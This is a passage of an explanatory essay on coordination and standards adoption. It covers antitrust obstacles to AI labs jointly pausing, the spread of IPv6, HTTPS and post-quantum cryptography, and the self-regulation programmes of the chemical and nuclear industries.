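AI developers face a harder version of the problem if they want to pause development together. An agreement to hold back products looks like a restriction of output, which courts usually condemn in the same way as price fixing. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, consequences for breaking them, and verification, would also help prove an illegal agreement. The railroads could rely largely on a shared date, but developers that could gain by continuing while their rivals stopped would need those features. A safety justification might not protect them, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive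 bidding endangered the public.

Lawyers disagree about how much these rules prevent. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports testimony by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. But Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

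AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", or seeking protection from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The southern railroads' actions partly support this suspicion, since the companies made a real improvement together and kept most of the proceeds.

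A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 is meant to let developers cooperate without colluding, by protecting those that share information about listed security risks or jointly delay a model because of them. Developers would have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay and, if challenged, prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. Just Security's contributors, who support the bill, advised its sponsors. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a legal duty to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but also considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

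## Internet protocols: slow IPv6, fast HTTPS, and the move to post-quantum cryptography

The southern railroads could agree on a gauge at a convention, but the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks, and nobody can order them all to change on the same day. A coordinated change was possible on ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew. On 1 January 1983 its managers moved its few hundred computers to a new protocol. The US Defense Department paid for the network, and a machine that hadn't changed could lose its connection.

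Since then each owner has decided when to adopt a new protocol, and some protocols have spread much faster than others. IPv6 gives the internet more addresses, HTTPS encrypts web pages, and post-quantum cryptography replaces encryption that a powerful quantum computer could break. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives the share of web requests that used each of them on the network of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for millions of sites:

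| Share of requests | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 93.97% | 95.10% |
| Post-quantum encryption | 32.04% | 57.30% |
| IPv6 | 31.25% | 29.54% |

Post-quantum encryption has almost twice the share of IPv6, although IPv6 dates from the 1990s and NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. IPv6's share fell during the year. The counts include automated traffic, which grew from 30% to 35% of requests and may use IPv6 less than people do.

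### Why IPv6 needs its own network

Every device that communicates over the internet needs an address. IPv4, introduced in 1983, uses 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. Engineers realised in the early 1990s that these would run out. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's protocols, published a successor, IPv6, in 1995 and revised it in 1998. IPv6 uses 128-bit addresses, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them.

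Each IPv4 packet has 32 bits for the sender's address and 32 for the receiver's. IPv6 addresses are too long to fit, so a computer that has only IPv4 can't send anything to one that has only IPv6. Any protocol with longer addresses would have had much the same problem, because old machines would still have had no way to reply, though critics sometimes blame IPv6's designers for it.

Most networks that adopt IPv6 run it alongside IPv4. They pay for the added protocol but can't switch off IPv4 until nearly everyone else has adopted IPv6 too. A website that added IPv6 in 2012 gained hardly any visitors, because almost everyone who could reach it over IPv6 could already reach it over IPv4.

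Google, Facebook and several big internet providers did try a common date, turning on IPv6 permanently on 6 June 2012. A network that ignored the launch lost nothing, unlike a railroad that missed the gauge change. Fewer than 1% of Google's users were connecting over IPv6 at the time, and the share didn't pass 10% until about the start of 2016.

### How address sharing removed the urgency

The internet's central registry handed out its last large blocks of IPv4 addresses in February 2011. The internet kept growing anyway, because network operators were already sharing addresses through network address translation.

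An internet provider gives a household one public address, and the home router gives each phone and laptop a private address that works only inside the home. When a laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the laptop's address with its own, attaches a port number and records which device the number stands for. The website replies to the router, which looks up the number and passes the page on to the laptop. There are 65,536 port numbers, so many devices can share one address. Many internet and mobile providers do the same on a larger scale, so that hundreds of customers share a single public address.

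Address sharing is a converter that connects private networks to the public one over IPv4. It helps only networks that stay on IPv4, unlike the adapter in the earlier example of ten firms, which also helped early switchers. Address sharing made IPv4 last decades longer than its designers had expected, and it gave each network that bought the equipment less reason to spend money on IPv6.

Some of the drawbacks of sharing addresses fall on people other than the provider. Outsiders can't easily start a connection to a device behind a shared address, which makes games and calling software harder to write. A website that blocks an address because of one abusive user locks out everyone else who shares it. Police may not be able to tell which customer was responsible for a crime.

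Belgium's police had this last problem, and in 2012 the country's largest providers agreed to put no more than 16 customers behind one IPv4 address. Belgium then had the world's highest share of IPv6 users for several years. Its providers may have had other reasons to move early, but the agreement made staying on IPv4 more expensive.

Other converters help networks that adopt IPv6. Some mobile operators, including T-Mobile in the United States, give phones only IPv6 addresses and translate the traffic when a phone contacts an IPv4 website. The operator can then run most of its network on one protocol without waiting for every website to adopt IPv6. Whether a converter speeds up or delays a transition seems to depend largely on whether it makes it easier to switch or to stay with the old standard.

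Like Belgium's limit, the price of IPv4 addresses encourages the move to IPv6. Since 2024, Amazon has charged its cloud customers half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address, or about $44 a year. According to Tom's Hardware, this probably prompted some engineers to add IPv6. A customer that can give up an address saves that money whether or not other networks adopt IPv6.

### Half of Google's users

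On 28 March 2026, Google measured IPv6 use at 50.1%, up from 46.33% a year earlier, according to ThreatCluster's *IPv6 Traffic Surges to 50% for a Day, Highlighting Adoption Trends* (2026). APNIC, the registry that distributes internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific, explains in *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) that this is the share of users who reach Google's services over IPv6. That day was a Saturday, and the figure is usually higher at weekends, when fewer people are on office networks.

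Other estimates were lower, at 43.13% from APNIC and 40.1% from Cloudflare. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, the network engineer Bush (2026) dismissed Google's milestone as "us humans looking at youtube" and pointed out that IPv6 made up only about 10% of traffic at the Seattle exchange, a large site where networks connect to one another. Among websites, more than half of measured hosts now offer IPv6, but CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* attributes much of this to a few large companies. When a hosting company turns on IPv6 for all its customers, thousands of sites adopt it without their owners doing anything.

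IPv6 adoption also varies widely between countries. In Brazil, 60% of users had IPv6 by 28 October 2026, according to APNIC data reported in Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*. Google's figures for 2025 put France above 80% and Spain closer to 10%, although both are rich countries with modern networks. France's regulator made IPv6 support a condition of the main 5G licences it awarded in 2020, but some French providers had adopted the protocol long before.

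China's government has directed IPv6 adoption through national plans. The country had 869 million active IPv6 users in December 2025, or 77.38% of its internet users, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (宫, 2026). But IPv6 carried only 34.55% of Chinese traffic in June 2026. At the end of 2025, its share was 70.85% on mobile networks and 32.38% on fixed ones. Mobile networks are probably ahead because operators control them and people replace their phones often, while home routers and company servers stay in place for years.

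The United States tried to spread IPv6 through government purchasing. In 2005 the White House budget office told federal agencies to make their core networks ready for IPv6 by June 2008. Agencies only had to show that their equipment could carry IPv6 traffic, and many then kept using IPv4. Purchasing rules from 2009 required new network equipment to support IPv6. These rules probably helped to make IPv6 a standard feature of routers, but buyers could leave the feature off. In 2020 the budget office told agencies to have 80% of their networked equipment running on IPv6 alone by late 2025. This test is more demanding because a machine without IPv4 has to use IPv6.

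Some of this delay may not be excess inertia. Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, has argued that the modern internet depends less on giving every device its own permanent address, because people find services by name and large companies deliver content from servers nearby. If Huston is right, address sharing is a cheap solution that suits most networks, as customary units suit an American dairy. Each network would still not account for the problems that sharing causes for game developers, police and wrongly blocked users.

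### What a website gains from HTTPS

A browser and a website using plain HTTP exchange readable text. Anyone who controls a network along the way, such as a café's Wi-Fi, can read a password or alter the page, and some internet providers used to insert advertisements. HTTPS encrypts the exchange and detects tampering. It also lets the browser use a certificate to check that it has reached the right site. A certificate is a signed file in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the site controls its domain name.

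HTTPS accounted for less than 30% of page loads in Firefox's usage data in early 2014. The share reached about 40% at the end of 2015, half in January 2017 and around 80% in early 2020. In the four weeks to 14 July 2026, HTTPS protected 98.60% of human traffic on Cloudflare's network, according to TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). Cloudflare's figure measures requests rather than page loads, so it isn't strictly comparable with Firefox's. China was an outlier at 86.79%, although Cloudflare sees little of the country's traffic.

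Unlike a network that adopted IPv6, a website could switch to HTTPS without waiting for others to follow. Browsers had supported HTTPS since the 1990s, so all visitors could use it immediately, and the site could redirect anyone who still arrived over HTTP. But many pages include images and advertisements from other companies, and a browser may block an insecure item on a secure page, so news sites in particular had to wait until their advertising suppliers had switched.

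Until the mid-2010s, most sites that didn't handle payments or passwords had little reason to adopt HTTPS. As with a safety standard, the owner paid for the certificate and the work, while much of the benefit went to visitors, who rarely knew they were at risk. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance gave engineers and large technology companies a strong reason to encrypt more traffic, but they didn't lower the cost of HTTPS for a small shop's website.

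Google's first step, announced in August 2014, was to rank HTTPS sites slightly higher in search results, though the change affected fewer than 1% of searches. This gave sites a reason to switch regardless of what others did, but a weak one. HTTPS use grew only gradually over the following year.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, removed most of the expense and manual work of adopting HTTPS. Certificates had often cost tens of dollars a year or more, and someone had to install and renew them by hand. Let's Encrypt issued them free, and its software let a server prove control of its domain, fetch a certificate and renew it automatically. By January 2019 it had issued more than 538 million certificates. Hosting companies could now turn on HTTPS for all their customers, as they could with IPv6, but HTTPS benefited each site immediately.

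Browser warnings put pressure on sites to leave HTTP. In January 2017 Chrome began labelling HTTP pages "Not secure" if they collected passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 Google extended the label to every HTTP page. Of the 100 most visited sites by Google's count, 37 used HTTPS by default in October 2016, 71 in October 2017 and 81 by February 2018. These sites could always afford certificates, so the free ones from Let's Encrypt can't explain their move. Let's Encrypt probably mattered more for the millions of small sites, which receive a minor share of all page loads.

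Browser makers also restricted useful features to secure pages. Chrome stopped giving a visitor's location to HTTP sites in 2016, so a map site needed HTTPS to show Chrome users where they were. The major browsers supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's basic protocol, only over encrypted connections.

The measures overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The timing and the record of the largest sites suggest that the search bonus contributed least, that free certificates made universal adoption affordable, and that warnings and restricted features got sites that could already afford certificates to switch.

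### Browser makers as gatekeepers

No law required most websites to adopt HTTPS, though the US government ordered its own agencies to do so in 2015. The pressure on private sites came from Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, which make the browsers that most people use. A site owner who dislikes Chrome's rules can't realistically ask visitors to install another browser.

A gatekeeper in this position can do much of what a mandate does. It can announce a deadline, penalize sites that miss it, and apply the rule to every site at the same time, so that no site gains an advantage by delaying. It can also act across borders, which national metrication boards could not.

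Google's power still has limits. A browser that warned people away from most of the web in 2014 would have annoyed its users, who could have moved to a competitor. Google therefore tightened the rules in stages as more sites switched, and Mozilla introduced warnings on password pages in the same month as Google. In October 2025 Google announced that Chrome 154, scheduled for October 2026, would by default ask users for permission before their first visit to a public site without HTTPS. This would inconvenience few people, since almost every public site they visited already used HTTPS.

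Browser makers have used the same power over the certificate authorities. An authority that checks identities carelessly saves money and exposes other people to fraud. In 2017, after finding that Symantec had issued certificates improperly, Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting the company's existing certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business that year. Google's action was closer to enforcing a safety standard than to coordinating a compatibility standard. It worked because a certificate that Chrome rejects is almost worthless.

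A gatekeeper can take the place of a mandate only if it wants the standard. Google had reason to want HTTPS because its business depends on people trusting the web, and encryption also stops internet providers from inserting their own advertisements. Browser makers had less reason to push IPv6, and a warning would have been of little use to people whose provider didn't offer it. Apple helped in a narrower way by requiring iPhone apps, from June 2016, to work on networks that had only IPv6. Developers complied because they needed Apple's app store, and mobile operators could then move their phones to IPv6 with less fear of breaking apps.

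### The post-quantum standards

Computers that have never communicated before use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. The usual methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a practical time. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them. No such machine exists yet, but an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once one is built.

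NIST began an open competition for replacements in 2016 and published three standards in August 2024. One of them, ML-KEM, is a method for agreeing on keys. The other two produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a certificate. ML-KEM and one of the signature methods, ML-DSA, are based on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

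Post-quantum key agreement has spread quickly. The share of user connections to Cloudflare that supported it rose from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026). By December, Cloudflare was reporting 73% of human connections, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

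Hardly any of these users chose to switch. Google turned on post-quantum key agreement by default in desktop Chrome in 2024, and Cloudflare had already enabled it for its customers. When a browser connects, it lists the methods it supports and the server picks one that both have, so a browser with the new method can still reach every old server. The most common version combines the new method with an elliptic-curve one, so an attacker has to break both. This made it less risky to adopt a young standard before anyone could be sure of it.

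Connections from Cloudflare's network to its customers' own servers were slower to change. Only about 10% of those servers supported the post-quantum method in February 2026, up from under 1% at the start of 2025. Cloudflare thinks growth accelerated when the makers of widely used encryption software turned the method on by default, so that companies could adopt it with a routine update. In September, Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026) described a system that tests which methods a customer's server supports and uses the post-quantum one where possible.

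Certificates are harder to move to post-quantum cryptography because the new signatures are much larger. An ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and a browser may have to check several signatures before it shows a page. Cloudflare and others are developing a compact certificate that avoids sending most of them. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue these certificates by the end of March 2027, but according to GeekRadar, Chrome won't trust them until its certificate programme approves Cloudflare.

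Cloudflare warns that organisations adding the new signatures must also disable the old methods, because an attacker could otherwise force a connection to fall back on them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A website can't reject old certificates or old devices until its partners and customers have replaced them, so this part of the transition has the same weakness as IPv6. Fallback helps old and new systems work together at the start, but the old risk remains for as long as anyone relies on it.

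### The warnings of December 2026

Governments had set dates before the latest discoveries. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an order President Trump signed in June, directs the budget office to require post-quantum key agreement on the most important federal systems by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. It also calls for a proposed rule, due by 19 December 2026, that would make many federal contractors comply by the end of 2030. The order offers other companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, only help with planning. According to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), separate rules require new purchases for systems that handle classified or military information to be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027.

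On 30 November Anthropic published mathematical results, found with its AI model Claude, that weakened some of the lattice problems behind the new standards. This might have given organisations a reason to wait for something better. However, Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explained that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said it remained confident in its standards.

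Two days later, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cybersecurity bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography already in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry and government to upgrade quickly. The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the call to upgrade that day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but did not commit to a common date.

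On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI explaining that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies had told the government and are withholding their methods. They also brought forward their own migration, as Cloudflare (2026) had done two days earlier.

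| Organisation or system | Target before December 2026 | Target on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, own systems | Several years away | First half of 2027 |
| Cloudflare, own products and network | 2029 | End of 2027 |
| Most important US federal systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures | No new date |
| UK organisations' highest-priority work | 1 January 2031 | Unchanged |

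The companies could change their plans within days because each was deciding for itself. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) reports that Britain's NCSC also called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable. A voluntary standard can respond faster than a law in this situation, though a company that brings its own deadline forward can also postpone it again.

A visible threat gives each organisation its own incentive to switch. Protection against a quantum computer that might arrive in the 2030s is easy to postpone, but a weakness that researchers have already found gives a security manager a reason to ask for money now. Such a discovery also makes organisations more confident that their suppliers and customers will switch, which matters for certificates. The move to IPv6 never had a similar push. The registry's last large blocks of IPv4 addresses ran out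 on a known date, but users noticed nothing because address sharing kept them connected.

The size of this effect is still unknown. Most of the measured growth in post-quantum encryption came before December and was due more to defaults than to alarm. The companies that changed their dates are also among the best prepared, and at least two of them know what the weaknesses are. Other organisations have to judge the danger from hints. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly. In *Silence at NIST,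 Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) complained that the people who could explain the discoveries were, as far as he understood, sworn to secrecy.

Secrecy may be necessary to keep attackers from using the weaknesses, but it makes the threat less visible to the organisations that most need persuading. A hospital or water company can't simply wait for a new browser version, because it may have old equipment that its maker no longer updates. The number of servers and devices that stop accepting the old methods will be a better sign of whether the warnings reach such organisations than the dates large technology companies announce.

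## Industry safety programmes in chemicals and nuclear power

Unlike replacing weak encryption, which mostly protects the company that does it and its customers, cutting a chemical company's toxic emissions mostly helps the people who live near its plants. This creates a collective action problem, because a competitor that doesn't cut its emissions has lower costs.

Two American industries each tried to police themselves after an accident at one company had damaged the reputation of all the others. The nuclear power industry founded an inspection body in 1979, and its plants have since become much more reliable. The chemical industry adopted a set of codes in 1989, and the evidence is that these did not reduce members' pollution, though they may have prevented some accidents.

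### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry responded with a programme called Responsible Care. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted its own version in October 1989.

American chemical companies were worried about their reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A well-run company could therefore do little by itself to win back public trust, and carelessness at any one company could damage the reputation of them all.

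The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents, workers' health, emergency planning, transport and the use of their products. The codes required certain procedures and staff but not specific results. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

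Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone by the time King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because of antitrust law.

### Free riders and firms with something to hide

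If Responsible Care had restored public trust in chemical companies, companies outside the association would have benefited without doing any of the work. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that firms can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits without joining. As in the earlier example of ten firms and a costly safety standard, a member could also free-ride, by signing the codes and changing little.

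*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses a further problem, adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the firms with the worst records. If nobody checks what members do, membership is most useful to a company that expects trouble, because after an accident it can tell a court or a newspaper that it was following accepted practice. A cleaner company needs that protection less and can't use membership to prove that it is cleaner.

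The membership figures are consistent with this. About 130 of some 1,500 chemical firms took part in 1990. They tended to be in the more polluting branches of the industry, and to emit more than other firms of their size in the same branch. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms then joined in large numbers or that clean ones left, so the pattern existed from the start and didn't get worse.

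Some of this also has a more innocent explanation. Members tended to be large, well known and concentrated in chemicals. A company like Du Pont had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that improving it was worth the cost even if other companies did nothing. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

### Members' pollution and accidents

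King and Lenox measured pollution with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal record of the toxic chemicals that American factories release each year. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a fairly mild solvent. They measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and branch of the industry.

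In King and Lenox's main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. When they looked at whether firms changed after joining or leaving, they found no statistically significant difference. But few firms joined or left after 1990, so a real effect would have been hard to detect this way.

The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half during the period. After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care began improving faster, while members continued at about their old pace, so the overall fall is not evidence that the programme sped up its members' progress. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the attention of campaigners and others towards non-members.

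Such comparisons can mislead because companies chose whether to join. If those that joined were already struggling to cut their pollution, they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. To address this, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses the circumstances of each company's other plants. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join Responsible Care. Its plant in Louisiana would then become a member's plant too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing plants like that one with non-members' plants comes closer to measuring the programme's own effect.

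Their published study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable non-member plants. Pollution from the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the difference was equal to nearly four years of that decline. The earlier version, with fewer plants, found no difference in pollution per employee on average, and an increase of 7% to 9% in some calculations. The size of the effect depends a good deal on the sample and the method, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution.

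The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

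One possible reason a programme would prevent accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, so the company keeps much of the benefit of preventing it. Advice from other members could then be enough to reduce accidents. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, so a company that already knew how to reduce them might still have had little reason to pay for it.

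The association later tightened the programme. In response to the research, it said it had replaced the codes with a "modernized management system" and would require outside verification for a new security programme (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member had to have an outside auditor certify its compliance.

Third-party certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no discernible effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small improvement. A likely explanation is that auditors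 who certify a management system check whether a company has the right procedures, and a company can have those without emitting any less. Anyone who relies on external auditors for AI companies would have to ask whether a company could pass the audit without being any safer.

### Why nuclear utilities began inspecting one another

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects nuclear plants. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, another national commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of that commission's report, describes how INPO works.

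Before the Three Mile Island accident, each nuclear utility behaved like an "island unto itself", according to Joseph Rees's history of the industry's reform, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the lesson utilities took from the accident, which was that a badly run plant anywhere in the country threatened every utility that owned a reactor, because the public and the government might not tolerate another accident.

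Reactor owners also shared some of the costs of an accident directly. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, explain that federal law then required about $660 million of cover for damage outside a plant. Private insurance provided part of this, and reactor owners would be charged for the rest after an accident. Chemical companies were not charged in this way when a competitor's plant exploded.

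### Inspections, grades and insurance

As of 2010, INPO inspected 66 sites, with 104 reactors and 26 owners, every two years. Each team had about 20 people, of whom about a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies just for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site watching people work and operators handle simulator exercises, and another week or two writing up and discussing the results. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to concentrate on ticking boxes. It also matched the industry's salaries so that its inspectors could be as expert as the people they were inspecting.

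INPO then graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of plants received a 1, slightly more received a 2, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. By 2010 a 5 would have meant shutting down the plant, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The public never saw the grades. Once a year INPO's president met the 26 chief executives in private and told them the grade of every site. Anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others. At dinner afterwards, INPO announced only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

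Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that attendance was compulsory. Michael Morris, whose company ran dozens of power plants, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his two Michigan reactors but knew less about two of his coal-fired units in Ohio.

A low grade also meant paying more for insurance. The utilities insured their plants against damage and interruptions through a company they owned jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which had access to INPO's grades and charged the best plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its insurance. No utility had ever tried to leave. Losing the insurance on a nuclear plant would cost far more than a utility could save by neglecting INPO's standards.

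The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, inspected plants itself and could order them to close. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of it as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO met NRC officials four times a year and told them if it found serious problems at a particular plant.

### Peach Bottom

The NRC's most important intervention in support of INPO concerned Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to the company's board, and the company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

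In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. A year later INPO described standards as "unacceptably low" and gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate met the chief executive privately in April 1986 and wrote to him again in May. The NRC criticised the company's management in June, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. INPO's inspectors had meanwhile found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

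On 24 March 1987, the NRC learned that some operators at two of Philadelphia Electric Company's reactors were sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the company to shut down one reactor within 36 hours. The other was already closed for refuelling. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) adds that operators had sometimes left the control room area unattended. Employees later told the company's investigators about video games and rubber-band fights, and about a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

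The company had hired General Electric engineers to make its operators more professional. The engineers tipped off the NRC after complaining to the company's managers without success. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate's own chronology attributes it to the reports of sleeping operators.

INPO had more influence over what happened next. In April 1987 it set up a panel of industry advisers at the company's request. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel, and told the regulator that the trouble was mainly at the plant, not at headquarters. INPO told a committee of the company's board that it disagreed. In September it gave the plant another rating of 5.

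In his January letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their posts while nobody at headquarters had been held responsible. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

INPO had found the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but the company had not fixed it despite private warnings and the lowest possible grade. The company seems to have taken INPO more seriously once it needed the regulator's permission to restart. The NRC staff also proposed penalties against both the company and individual operators, which INPO had no power to impose.

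### How much of the improvement was due to INPO

American nuclear plants improved enormously after the 1980s. INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, gave the figures to the oil spill commission in August 2010, and World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports them:

| Measure | 1980s | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum output that a typical reactor produced | About 63% | About 91% |
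| Automatic shutdowns per reactor each year | About seven | Typically none |
| Workers' routine exposure to radiation | Six times the 2010 level | One-sixth of the 1980s level |

INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for these improvements. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained decades of experience, and utilities had a commercial reason to keep their reactors running. Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite this problem when explaining why they studied chemicals. The figures also don't measure the risk of a severe accident, because such accidents are too rare to track from year to year.

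The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether a body that the industry funds can be impartial. Outsiders can't easily check either criticism of INPO because its grades are secret. Secrecy may encourage plant staff to speak openly to inspectors, but it also prevents neighbours and investors from putting pressure on a bad plant.

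### Why the nuclear programme had more force

The two programmes differed in nearly every respect that might matter:

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO around 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 130 to 160 chemical firms, out of about 1,500 | All 26 nuclear utilities |
| Harm from another company's accident | Damage to reputation, risk of new rules | The same, plus a share of the cost |
| Rivalry | Many members competed directly | Limited at first by price regulation |
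| Inspection | Self-assessment | Visiting team every two years |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association never used | Ranking among peers, insurance costs, possible loss of cover |
| Regulator | Enforced pollution law but not the codes | Could close a plant and heard from INPO about serious problems |

With only two programmes to compare, we can't tell how much each difference contributed. But certification had little effect in the chemical industry, so outside inspection was probably not enough on its own.

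Both programmes used peer pressure. According to the oil spill commission, executives of leading chemical companies pressed others at industry meetings to follow the codes. But they had to rely on each company's own account of its progress, while the nuclear executives knew what INPO's inspectors had found. It's also easier to put pressure on one of 26 companies than on one of 160, and the hundreds of chemical firms outside the association weren't at the meetings.

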